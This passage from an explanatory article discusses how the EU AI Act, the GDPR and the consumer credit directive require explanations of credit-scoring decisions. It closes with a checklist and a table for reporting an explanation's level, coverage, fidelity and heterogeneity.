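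A provider develops a system, and a deployer, such as the lender, uses it. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the provider's instructions must also describe the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. These instructions concern the whole model, but a deployer may need local explanations to interpret a single output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation to communicate the explanation's limitations, and argues that cards about individual decisions could help providers comply with Article 13.

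The later dates for Article 13 come from an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the changes from the original dates, which were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general application date, and the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that it owes no explanation before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, so the duty can apply without the classification rules.

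The amended Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supports the deployer. With some exceptions, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that has used the same 500-tree model since 2026 might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

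Interpretations of Article 86 also differ. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* refers to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A lender might read this narrowly and tell an applicant that the model produced a score, an employee considered it, and the score was too high. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. Under this reading, the applicant would need to know which facts about her led to the score.

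An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already includes a right to an explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. Article 86 may cover more decisions, because it applies to those made "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include decisions by an employee who used the output. The GDPR right covers decisions that are solely automated, although the CJEU ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

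Article 86 may not matter much for credit scoring, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski argues that the consumer credit directive does. Article 18(8) of the directive requires lenders that use automated processing in a credit assessment to give consumers a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states had to apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. The word "logic" again leaves the level of explanation open. Górski points out that it could refer to how the data affect outputs in general, how they affected one consumer's result, or several other kinds of information.

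### Explanations for groups in law

None of these provisions explicitly requires an explanation of how a model treats a group. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* also finds no explicit requirement for transparency about a system's fairness. An applicant could receive a perfect explanation of her own refusal and still not know whether the model treats other self-employed people the same way.

The GDPR requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing before they begin. In 2020, Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argued that these assessments should produce explanations at several levels: for the system as a whole, for groups and for individuals. Checking a system for discrimination would then also provide material for explaining it to the people it affects.

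One objection is that an impact assessment is mainly an internal document, so the proposal depends on organisations publishing at least part of it. The AI Act may give them another reason to prepare the group explanations. Article 27 requires some deployers, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, to identify the groups a high-risk system is likely to affect. The 2026 amendment lets them refer to their GDPR assessment instead of repeating the work. Like Article 13, this duty applies to Annex III systems from December 2027.

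### A checklist for reporting an explanation

Whichever law applies, anyone who publishes an explanation should report:

- **Level:** whether it covers one prediction, a group or the whole model.
- **Inputs covered:** the conditions that define them, how many cases they include, and which cases served as the comparison.
- **Fidelity there:** how well the explanation reproduces the model's predictions for those inputs, measured on cases not used to build it.
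- **Heterogeneity:** how far individual effects differ from the reported figure, with the smallest and largest effects.

These entries describe explanations of credit history in the simplified lending model:

| | "A long history would reduce your risk to 12%." | "For the self-employed, a short history adds 20 points." | "On average, a short history adds 12 points." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | One prediction | Intermediate | Global |
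| Inputs covered | One refused applicant | Self-employed applicants, half of the total | All applicants |
| Fidelity there | Exact when the lender runs the changed record | The credit history curve reproduces 100% of the variation in predictions | The credit history curve reproduces 41% of the variation in predictions |
| Heterogeneity | Not applicable | None | Standard deviation of 8 points; effects from 4 to 20 |
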